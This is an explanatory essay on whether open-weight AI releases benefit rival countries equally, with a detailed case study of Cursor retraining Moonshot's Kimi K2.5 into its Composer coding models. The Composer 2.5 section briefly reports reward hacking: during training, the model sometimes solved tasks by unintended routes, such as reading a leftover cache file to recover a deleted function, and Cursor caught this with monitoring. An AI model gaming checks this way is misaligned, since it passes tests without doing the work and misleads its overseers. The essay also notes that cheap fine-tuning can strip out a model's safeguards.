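# Reciprocal use of open-weight AI models: can a rival build on a released model as easily as its creator?

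## What an open-weight release hands over and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds to an input. The laboratory that trained and released the model, its creator, usually keeps the training data and much of the training code. Weights cross borders as easily as any other file, so a rival (a laboratory, company or military in a competing country) can start from the same numbers as everyone else. The conclusion some people draw, that publishing weights favours no country over another, depends on how much of a model's value is in the file. This is hard to judge without knowing how developers make these models.

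### Weights and the stages of training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The weights are the fixed factors in that computation. An algorithm sets them during training by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that improves the model's predictions. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of numerical dials. Developers state a model's size in parameters, which for practical purposes are the weights.

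Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. An expert, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, is a small stack of weight matrices inside one layer of the model, not a separate model. In each layer, a router scores all the experts for each incoming token and sends the token to the few that score highest. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 of these experts in each of 92 layers and picks 16 per token, with two more that run on every token. Developers therefore quote two sizes for such models. K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, so less than 4% of the model is used for each token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, but the machine needs enough memory for all the parameters because the next token may go to any of the experts.

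Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to give high probability to the token that comes next. Formally, the algorithm lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over that text. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained K2, its earlier trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on a large new body of text or code, and it can take nearly as much work as the original pretraining. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

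Post-training is everything that follows, and it mainly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the behaviour its developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program that runs and checks the answer) scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The gains can be large. When Ai2, an American non-profit institute, applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training, although it includes in this category techniques that let a finished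 model use more computing power on each answer.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes the familiar case, in which a smaller model learns from a more capable one. Creators also distil from their own models. Diogenes's *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot first put K3 through supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine specialist versions that differed in subject area and reasoning effort, and finally distilled the specialists into one model. The published weights are those of this final model.

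### Changing a model after downloading it

"Fine-tuning" a released model can refer to efforts of very different size. Full retraining updates every weight. It needs memory for the weights and for several more numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. For a model like K3, this is a serious industrial project (Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips just to run it). An adapter is a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay unchanged. In the common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and only they are trained. A square matrix of K3's internal width, 7,168, has about 51 million entries. If the shorter dimension of B and A is 16, they have about 229,000 entries between them, less than half of one percent as many.

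Adapters are good for giving a model a house style, a file format or the vocabulary of a trade. Cheap fine-tuning is also enough to strip out safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that people can use it to alter an open-weight model's outputs with minimal cost and effort. To add a large body of new knowledge or a new ability, developers generally turn to continued pretraining or full-scale reinforcement learning. The effective-use delay, which is the time between the publication of weights and when a given actor can put them to real use, therefore depends a good deal on which of these changes the actor wants to make.

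Holding the weights helps with distillation too. Someone who queries a closed model over the internet mostly gets text back, while someone with K3's weights can record the probability the model assigned to each of the 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary at every step. That is far more information per word, and no provider can cut off their access.

### Open-weight and open-source

In software, open source means that outsiders can read, modify and redistribute the code. In AI, the term is looser. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" releases exclude the training data or the full code, without which nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the same distinction to Scientific American and worried that users of an open-weight model may not know what is in it. Chinese official usage tends to merge "open source" and "open weights". People's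 Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source" in AI primarily refers to open weights.

Downloading a model also does not give the user unlimited permission. Moonshot released K2 under a slightly modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which required only the biggest commercial users to display the model's name. Willison (2026) observed that the K3 licence is no longer labelled a modified MIT licence and is more restrictive. A company with revenue above $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before reselling K3 as a cloud service, a threshold that Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls "comically low". This requirement constrains commercial hosts but would probably constrain a foreign government much less, and Özcan and colleagues regard the enforceability of such terms as limited in general.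 The creator also cannot recall the files once they are released.

### What the creator keeps

Training data is the most important omission. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot described how it collected K3's data but did not release the data. A rival who wants to train the model further has to guess the original mixture, and a poor guess can erode abilities the model already has. Releases usually also omit the filters that removed material from the data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. An outsider can test for such a gap, but the weights come with no record of what the creator removed.

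Creators seldom publish a model's earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A long run produces hundreds of them. Many developers finish pretraining with ever smaller adjustments on their best data, so a checkpoint from before that final phase can be a better starting point for adding new knowledge than the finished model. Creators also seldom publish the optimizer state, the running averages of recent adjustments that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Someone without it can still train the model but has to rebuild those averages from scratch, and the model may lose some performance before training settles.

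A release may leave out even the base model. Moonshot published base and post-trained checkpoints for K2, but announced only post-trained ones for K2.5. The model card for K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, describes a post-trained model that always reasons before it answers, and lists no base model. Without one, a rival that wants the model to behave differently must train on top of Moonshot's post-training.

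Reinforcement learning needs environments: tasks, a simulated computer or other setting in which the model attempts them, and graders. Moonshot trained K3 for agent work in 51 million small virtual machines, according to codepointer. K3 is a mixed case because Moonshot published the software that manages these machines, but the software is of limited use without good tasks, which are training data. K3.1 Pro illustrates how much tasks can matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. By Moonshot's own measurement, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's in-house test of long coding tasks, against 55.95% for K3. Creators also keep internal tests like this one, so outsiders can read the scores but cannot run the test on a version they have modified.

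Moonshot was unusually generous with serving code, the software that runs a model efficiently for many users at once. Diogenes counted six engineering repositories in the K3 release, all under looser licences than the weights, including fast attention code and a library for moving tokens between experts on different chips. Some of this code can also be used for training. An outside host still has work to do before it can match the costs of Moonshot's own service, which can reuse earlier computation for over 90% of input in coding work, according to the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026).

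The weights also don't record much of a laboratory's know-how about training and serving a model well, such as data mixtures, settings, failed attempts and engineering practice. This knowledge is harder to put in a file, though a technical report can pass on some of it. The creator also has its next model, which is unreleased and often already in training.

Ai2, by contrast, releases much more than weights. On 30 November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five small base models, along with the data and code behind them. According to *Olmicro*, the release also includes every intermediate checkpoint and the full training state. Ai2 had followed the same policy a year earlier with the flagship model family described in *Olmo 3*. Users can trace that family's outputs back to the training data.

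| | Kimi K3 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Base model | None on the model card | All five are base models |
| Intermediate checkpoints | None on the model card | 1,707 |
| Optimizer state | None on the model card | Published with the training state |
| Training data | Collection method only | Published |
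| Training code | Parts, mainly infrastructure | Published |
| Evaluations | Scores, some from in-house tests | Published |

With Olmicro, a rival could go back to the middle of training, change the data and carry on, as Ai2's own staff could. But the largest Olmicro model is about a thousandth the size of K3, and oaoage notes that it falls short of other base models whose makers put more weight on mathematics and code, so it is more useful for research than for its capabilities. One recent model may narrow the gap between complete releases and strong ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to the Kimi K2 discussed above, presents a 375-billion-parameter model as open source and ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most of its tests of coding and agent work. But developers use the term "open source" loosely, so the label alone does not establish how much of the training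 process was released.

### Who releases what in late 2026

In 2023 the main supplier of open-weight models was the American company Meta, which released its Llama models that year. Many Chinese developers started from them. Some continued Llama's pretraining on Chinese text. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi models but trained the weights itself, which is much more expensive than starting from released weights.

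The flow has since largely reversed. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, drew wide attention to the country's open-weight releases with its R1 model in early 2025, and Chinese laboratories now supply most of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot put K3's weights online on 27 July 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has the same total size, followed in early November. The leading American laboratories keep their best models on their own servers, though OpenAI and Google publish separate, less capable open-weight families. The American start-up Thinking Machines also released an open-weight model, Inkling, in July.

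Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed the best closed models at launch, though the gap was small. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its general index, compared with 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

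The value of such a release to a rival depends partly on whether other models, from any source, would serve the rival about as well. In July, K3 had no close substitute among open-weight models. The next-highest open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index was GLM-5.2, also Chinese, at 51.1 points.

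## The argument that open releases help every country equally

People often assume that open-weight releases favour nobody without setting out why. Put as an argument, the view has four premises:

1. Everyone receives the same file.
2. Whoever has the file can improve it about as well as its creator.
3. The strategic value of a release lies in what people build on the file.
4. No law stops anyone from using the file, and nobody is afraid to use it.

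The conclusion is that a release gives no country an advantage over another.

The claim that everyone receives the same file is very nearly true. Weights are what economists call a non-rival good, meaning that one user's copy leaves no less for the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

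The premise about law and fear is weaker. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House was considering whether to put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Americans would then need a licence for access. Francis (2026), a former policy researcher who now runs an AI company, thought a complete ban would be nearly impossible because the files are so easy to download, but that officials could pressure large regulated companies into avoiding them.

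China has its own reasons to be cautious about American AI. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, pointed out that China's Great Firewall blocks American AI services that their providers already refuse to offer there. Lohn suggested that the Communist Party may fear relying on technology that a foreign power could cut off in a crisis, and that it knows AI systems can carry their designers' values. Nobody can cut off a file that a Chinese laboratory has already downloaded, so with open weights the first concern applies only to later versions, but the concern about values remains.

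Most of the published disagreement is about where the strategic value of an open release comes from. If it comes only from what people build with the model, it doesn't matter who released it. But a release can also win customers and influence for its creator, or take revenue from the creator's competitors even if nobody improves the model.

### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Someone who calls open releases symmetric may mean any of three things. Equal access means everyone can get the same file at the same time on the same terms. Equal ability to build means a rival can get as far with the file as its creator can with the same effort. Equal net benefit means that, after all gains and losses are counted, no country's position relative to the others has changed.

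Bostrom gives an example from mining in which companies have equal access to a technique but benefit unequally. One company develops a way to reach ore that it could not previously exploit. Every other mining company is free to copy the technique, but it is valuable only to those with the right kind of ore. Bostrom calls the ore a complementary asset, meaning something whose value the new idea increases. For a released model, the complementary assets include chips, engineers, data and customers.

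The release of Kimi K3 gave everyone equal access to the model, but not equal ability to use it or equal benefit from it. On the day Moonshot put the weights online, a university without a data centre, an American cloud company and Anthropic could all download the same file. The university could do little with it because it had far too few chips to run the model. The cloud company could run K3, retrain it and, with Moonshot's agreement, sell it as a service. Anthropic could run it too, but already had a slightly stronger model, so it gained little from K3, while its customers gained a cheaper alternative. The cloud company and Anthropic are both American, so the effect on even a single country combines gains and losses.

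Countries that are equally good at building on a released model can still get unequal net benefits from it. Bostrom (2017) said in a presentation that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower, perhaps from a couple of years to a few months, and to zero if openness were total. Suppose the leader's best model scores 60 on some test, the follower's scores 45, and a third laboratory publishes a model that scores 57. The follower gains 12 points and the leader gains none, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that countries start from about the same place. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reached a similar result with a formal model, in which a release adds most to whoever would otherwise wait longest for a substitute.

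### A laboratory that gets only the weights

Comparing real companies can't easily show whether a rival can improve a model as well as its creator, because a rival that does worse may just have fewer chips or less experienced staff. A thought experiment can remove those differences. Suppose laboratory A trains a model and publishes only the weights. Laboratory B, in a competing country, has equally able staff and the same number and type of chips. Can B improve the model as well as A can?

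For many purposes, B can build on the model as easily as A can. B can run the model, test it, train adapters for it, remove its safeguards and distil it into smaller models. It may need some weeks to write serving code as efficient as A's, but none of these jobs requires knowing how A trained the model. B can also make larger changes, as the American company Cursor has done with a Chinese model, but it would be at a disadvantage to A.

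In continued pretraining, B would have to find a good data mixture by trial and error, and each trial would use chips that A can spend on the improvement itself. In reinforcement learning, B is a capable laboratory and could use its own tasks and graders, but it would have to experiment to learn which skills A had already improved as far as possible.

In a forum post, Banerjee considered a very similar case, in which attackers steal a closed model's weights. Banerjee argued that the thieves would learn the model's architecture "but not much else", and so would gain few insights into how to do the research. The exception is a model trained on its creator's internal documents, because a thief could extract trade secrets by asking it questions. According to the research organisation RAND, the rest is so hard to recover because insights about algorithms are spread across code, documents, messages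 and people's memories, while a company can keep weights on a few secure servers.

RAND also reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. If A's unpublished methods were worth a year of this progress, B would need about 2.8 times as much computing power as A to train an equally good successor, and nearly three times as long with the same number of chips. A year is probably too much to assume for two equally able laboratories, because B's staff would have made discoveries of their own. If A's methods were worth three months, the factor would be about 1.3.

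On the other hand, B did not pay to develop the model. Research and training can account for more than half of computing costs at major laboratories, according to Francis. While A was training the model it later published, B could have used its own chips to train another one. If B keeps that model private, it has its own methods, its own model and A's model, while A has only what it made itself. So B could be worse than A at improving A's model and still have an overall advantage.

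The answer also depends on how much A publishes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside developers can understand a model better and adapt it more easily when they also have its training data, code, evaluation tools and documentation. If A released all of these, as Ai2 did with Olmicro, B could repeat A's steps and would mainly lack A's unwritten experience. The leading laboratories rarely release this much. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the same commission that heard Lohn, Luong (2026) notes that competition gives AI companies strong incentives to keep training know-how, infrastructure design and the composition of their data secret. This secrecy is what one would expect if much of the advantage lay in those things, though companies also guard some things out of habit.

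### Writers who see gains for both sides

The best-known statement that American and Chinese releases help each other comes from Tiezhen Wang. Until May 2026, Wang was an engineer at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and worked with Asian laboratories on their open releases. In an interview for the news site Rest of World (Lo, 2026, *OpenAI or Deepseek?*), Wang said that open releases were "like helping each other, not competing like a zero-sum game". Wang claimed that both countries benefit but did not say that they benefit equally. The claim could be true even if one country gained ten times as much as the other.

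Wang's best evidence is a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek that has become the default in many American research labs. In a longer conversation, *China's open-source ecosystem and the future of AI bootstrapping* (Shao and Wang, 2026), Wang recalled that outsiders were trying many ways to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, until DeepSeek released R1 along with the recipe for it. Open developers then settled on one approach. This is good evidence that published research helps everyone, but developers mostly gained a method, which DeepSeek could have described without releasing any weights.

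Wang also does not think that everyone can build equally well on a released model. Wang told Rest of World that outsiders have to spend engineering time before they can run it, so the laboratory that made it starts with an advantage. A laboratory can also publish a fine-tuned model and keep the base model to sell. Wang suspects that closed American laboratories learn from DeepSeek without saying how much, which would put them in something like the position of laboratory B.

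Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, want the American and Chinese governments to treat open models for civilian use as a global public good. This is a strong case for equal access, but they do not claim that every country would benefit equally. They think a ban on open-weight models would hurt the United States more than China, because American companies would have to pay more than everyone else for the same thing. They also say Chinese laboratories gain from releasing models because researchers around the world help improve them and foreign cloud companies bear much of the cost of running them.

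Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for repression or permanent military superiority, and he considers openness "irrelevant" to that danger. The most dangerous model, he writes, might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services. This is perhaps the best reason to think that releases matter little to the balance of power between states. If a government's strength depends on the best model it can build, what its laboratories publish is secondary, and Amodei accordingly puts more weight on restricting chip sales and large-scale distillation. But a government that cannot build a strong model would still gain from downloading one.

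### Writers who see a national advantage

Kimi K3's debut prompted American technology companies to defend open weights in an open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July 2026. Just over 20 companies signed at first, and the list grew to more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

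The signatories expect openness to "extend American technological leadership", so they are predicting that the United States will benefit more than other countries. Their main argument is that the United States will win by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and that open weights make this cheaper and let each organisation keep control of what it builds. But Chinese factories and hospitals can download the same files, so the United States will gain more only if American organisations are better at using them. The signatories seem to know this, because they ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, most of which an open-weight release leaves out.

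Many signatories also have money at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side, including among academics, whose research depends on open models, and closed laboratories, which have high valuations to protect.

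Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will adapt an open one instead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the country whose models they choose will collect the commercial returns and gain lasting influence over standards and security. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) expects people to adopt the best models wherever they come from, and recommends that American companies compete with Chinese releases.

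The same argument was made about American models. After Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* played down the danger. It argued that China gained little from the Llama model, which was old and comparable to China's own models, and that restricting American releases would mainly hand the world market to China. On this view, equal access makes a release attractive to the rest of the world, and the releaser then benefits more than other countries do.

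### Writers who see a loss for American laboratories

Other writers attribute the harm to the model being free. Francis argues that a company hosting an open-weight model pays only to run it, while OpenAI and Anthropic must also recover their development costs. If this destroys their incentive to invest, Francis warns, American military power could suffer, because private customers now finance models that the armed forces also use. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the price. Shao and Graylin, who welcome the competition, report that DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task than OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.6 Luna, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

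Even if every country had equal access to open models and were equally able to build on them, the net benefit would still be unequal. Suppose customers who pay an American laboratory $5 billion a year switch to American hosts of a free Chinese model, and pay them $1 billion. The customers save $4 billion and no money leaves the country, but the laboratory has $5 billion less to spend on its next model. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the start-up founder bturtel writes that start-ups like bturtel's benefit from training on Chinese weights, but that an American company has less reason to spend billions on a model when a better one might appear tomorrow for free. Whether the United States loses overall depends on whether its next frontier model matters more than what the customers do with their savings.

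These writers disagree about intent. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing subsidises its producers and then floods foreign markets. Shao and Graylin reply that there was no grand strategy, and that private companies chose openness because they could not get enough chips. Francis writes that releasing weights looks like a brilliant attack on a foreign industry "if one models China as a homogeneous and rational actor". Whatever the motive, the effect on American revenue depends on how many customers switch, and Francis allows that many may go on preferring American models.

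Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, raises the question of who paid to develop an open model. In *China's AI Heist* (Foreign Affairs, May 2026), Jared Dunnmon describes open-weight models that run on laptops and phones as a new front in the competition between the United States and China. He grants that anyone can download and modify these models, but he objects to what the essay's subtitle calls Beijing's "unauthorized 'distillation'". If Chinese laboratories trained their models on the outputs of American ones, then everyone receives the same files, but American companies paid for part of what went into them. The strongest reason to care about this comes from Amodei, who argues that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow and brings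 them to within a few months of the American frontier.

How much of K3 came from distillation is disputed. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of it in July, Moonshot denied the charge, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. Chan considers distillation a real problem but thinks K3 is too close to the best American models for it to be the whole explanation. If the charge is largely true, Artzi's worry about money applies to both countries. Volunteers can sustain an open-source software project with their own labour, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. Open models that depend on closed ones are, as Artzi puts it, "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and they would improve more slowly if the closed laboratories could no longer pay.

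## How far rivals have got by training on each other's models

Real companies are never as evenly matched as laboratories A and B, but some have retrained a model from a competing country and published the results. The best documented case is Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model made by retraining Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models, so we can estimate how much Cursor's retraining added.

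### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor first chose among three open-weight models, all Chinese: K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It compared them on basic abilities and ignored their scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning changes agent skills so much that those scores predict little about the finished model. One test consisted of questions about programming libraries that earlier Composer models had needed to look up. In another, the model had to reconstruct a file after many edits. Cursor also measured how well each model predicted the company's private code, which none of them should have seen in training. K2.5 answered 83.2% of the library questions, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, but DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

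Cursor calls K2.5 its "base model", but Moonshot had announced only post-trained checkpoints of K2.5. So Cursor probably started from a model that could already follow instructions and work as an agent, and trained it further.

Cursor then continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code. It used most of the computing power on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then a smaller amount on passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long files, and finished with a short round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this stage helped, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Three copies got different amounts of continued pretraining and then identical reinforcement learning. The better a copy had become at predicting Cursor's code, the higher the reward it later received. Cursor had neither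 Moonshot's training data nor its data mixture, so the result is fairly good evidence that an outsider can add useful knowledge without them.

For reinforcement learning, Cursor gave the model tasks like those its customers set. Each task had a codebase in its own virtual machine and the same tools as the real editor. This training changed all the model's weights, not just those of an adapter. Cursor rewarded correct, concise code and penalised long-winded work. The penalty rose steeply at first and then more slowly, so wasted steps reduced the reward most on easy tasks. Cursor ran a second copy of its production servers just for training, and each of its machine clusters could start more than 500 virtual machines per second.

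Few companies that download a model have anything like this. Cursor had much of it before K2.5 existed, because it had already trained two Composer models. The second, Composer 1.5, scored higher than K2.5 on Cursor's own test. This helps explain why Cursor's effective-use delay was so short. SemiAnalysis notes that K2.5's model card lists a change dated 29 January 2026, and Composer 2 was out by 20 March, about seven weeks later.

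Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model settle on solutions it could already find. If they are right, an outsider can use it to bring out abilities that the creator put into the weights, but not to add many new ones. Cursor tested this while training Composer 2 by giving the model several attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that had only become more consistent would gain little on this measure. Composer 2's score on it rose during training, as did its average score, so some of the solutions were probably new.

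### What the retraining added

Cursor's main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The
median task description is only 390 characters long, but the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in common public tests. K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, which put Composer 2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%).

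This is a big improvement, but one would expect the biggest gain on CursorBench, because Cursor wrote it and Composer 2 had trained with the tools used in the test. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bugs from public projects in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. The gain shrinks from about 25 points to 14 and then to 9 as the tasks become less like Cursor's product.

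Even these figures may overstate the gains from retraining, because they come from running K2.5 in Cursor's harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions, and a model generally does better in one it was trained with. When Moonshot tested K2.5 in its own setup, the model got 50.8% on Terminal-Bench and 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 scored 11 points higher than that on the first test and less than one point higher on the second. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* itself describes the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual as similar.

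### Composer 2.5 and Moonshot's own next model

Beating the released model is easier than keeping up with its creator, who is also improving it. In the spring of 2026, a Chinese company and an American one each released a new model that improved on K2.5. Moonshot, which created K2.5, published K2.6 on 20 April, and Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

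| Model | Who trained it | Who tested it | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Moonshot | 50.8% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Cursor | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Cursor | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Moonshot | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Cursor | 69.3% | 79.8% |

Moonshot, which publishes its models under the Kimi brand, reported the scores for K2.6, and those for Composer 2.5 come from Cursor's product page, *Composer*. Composer 2.5 is ahead by about three points on both tests. That lead is too small to mean much, since the same K2.5 weights scored eight points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual depending on who ran the test. The two companies seem to have got about equally far in coding.

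DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's independent coding agent index, with 63 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own maker's harness and at a high reasoning setting. Composer 2.5 beat both when they ran in Cursor's harness. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for the top Claude configuration.

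The improvement over Composer 2 came largely from synthetic tasks that Cursor made itself, using 25 times as many as before. To make one kind of task, Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working program that comes with many tests. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the tests show whether it has succeeded. The model sometimes succeeded in ways Cursor did not want. In one case, it used a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Cursor found such cases with monitoring tools.

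Cursor also changed how the model learned from its mistakes. A coding attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which step went wrong. When the model made a bad step, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point and recorded the model's new probabilities for what to write next. It then trained the model to give those probabilities without the hint. In effect, this distills the model from a version of itself that has seen the hint, so it doesn't require a stronger model from Moonshot or anyone else.

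#### How much computing power each side used

Cursor says it contributed 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5, which leaves 15% for Moonshot's training of K2 and K2.5. For Composer 2, Cursor's Lee Robinson said in a post quoted by Dataconomy that the starting model accounted for about a quarter. If both figures were calculated the same way, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the starting model, and nearly six times as much (85/15) on Composer 2.5.

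These ratios allow a rough estimate of the compute each company used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including the 15.5 trillion used for K2. That comes to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot. Multiplying by 85/15 gives about 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Cursor. Build Fast with AI reads Cursor's chart as assigning 7.5% each to K2 and K2.5, which fits the nearly equal numbers of tokens used in those two stages.

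Nobody can do the same calculation for K2.6, because Moonshot's announcement gives no computing figure. It also doesn't state that K2.6 started from K2.5's weights, although handyai notes in *Model Drop* that the two have the same base architecture. The scores therefore don't show whether Cursor was at a disadvantage as an outsider. If Moonshot used a tenth as much computing as Cursor, it was much more efficient, and Cursor made up for it by using more computing. If Moonshot used as much as Cursor, Cursor had no visible handicap.

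Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing power used to make its model. This shows that making a competitive product from downloaded weights can take several times as much computing power as making the weights did. VentureBeat took the large share as a sign that the starting model mattered less than people thought, but the share doesn't measure how much the starting model contributed to the result. Cursor's reinforcement learning worked on a model that could already write good code, and the same amount of training on a weak model would probably have achieved much less.

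#### Why the comparison is imperfect

Cursor had some advantages over Moonshot that were unrelated to who created K2.5. Its editor gives it a stream of real programming work, and it uses customers' reactions as a reward signal in live training, sometimes releasing several improved checkpoints in a day. Moonshot sells coding tools too, but its models had to serve many other purposes. Cursor also trained on Nvidia's B300 chips, which American export controls make hard for a Chinese company to get.

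The companies also had different aims. Cursor wanted a cheap and fast coding agent for one product, while Kimi's results for K2.6 cover coding, mathematics, web research, office work and images. K2.7-Code, a coding model that Moonshot released on 12 June, would be a closer match for Composer 2.5. SemiAnalysis reports that it scored 21.8% higher than K2.6 on Moonshot's in-house coding test while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. Cursor did not report Composer 2.5's score on that test, so the two models can't be compared directly on it.

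Cursor's case still shows that an outsider can make large improvements to a released model without its training data, earlier checkpoints or original reinforcement learning tasks. It is much weaker evidence about what a laboratory could do with the same chips as the creator but no special source of data.

### The agreement behind Composer

Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. After outsiders worked out where the model came from, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence. The omission was sensitive because K2's licence has a rule about displaying the model's name.

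Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks AI is an American company that runs open-weight models for customers and helps train them. For Composer 2, Fireworks ran the copies of the model that attempted the tasks, while Cursor's own system updated the weights and sent Fireworks the changes after every training step. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanks both Fireworks and the Kimi team.

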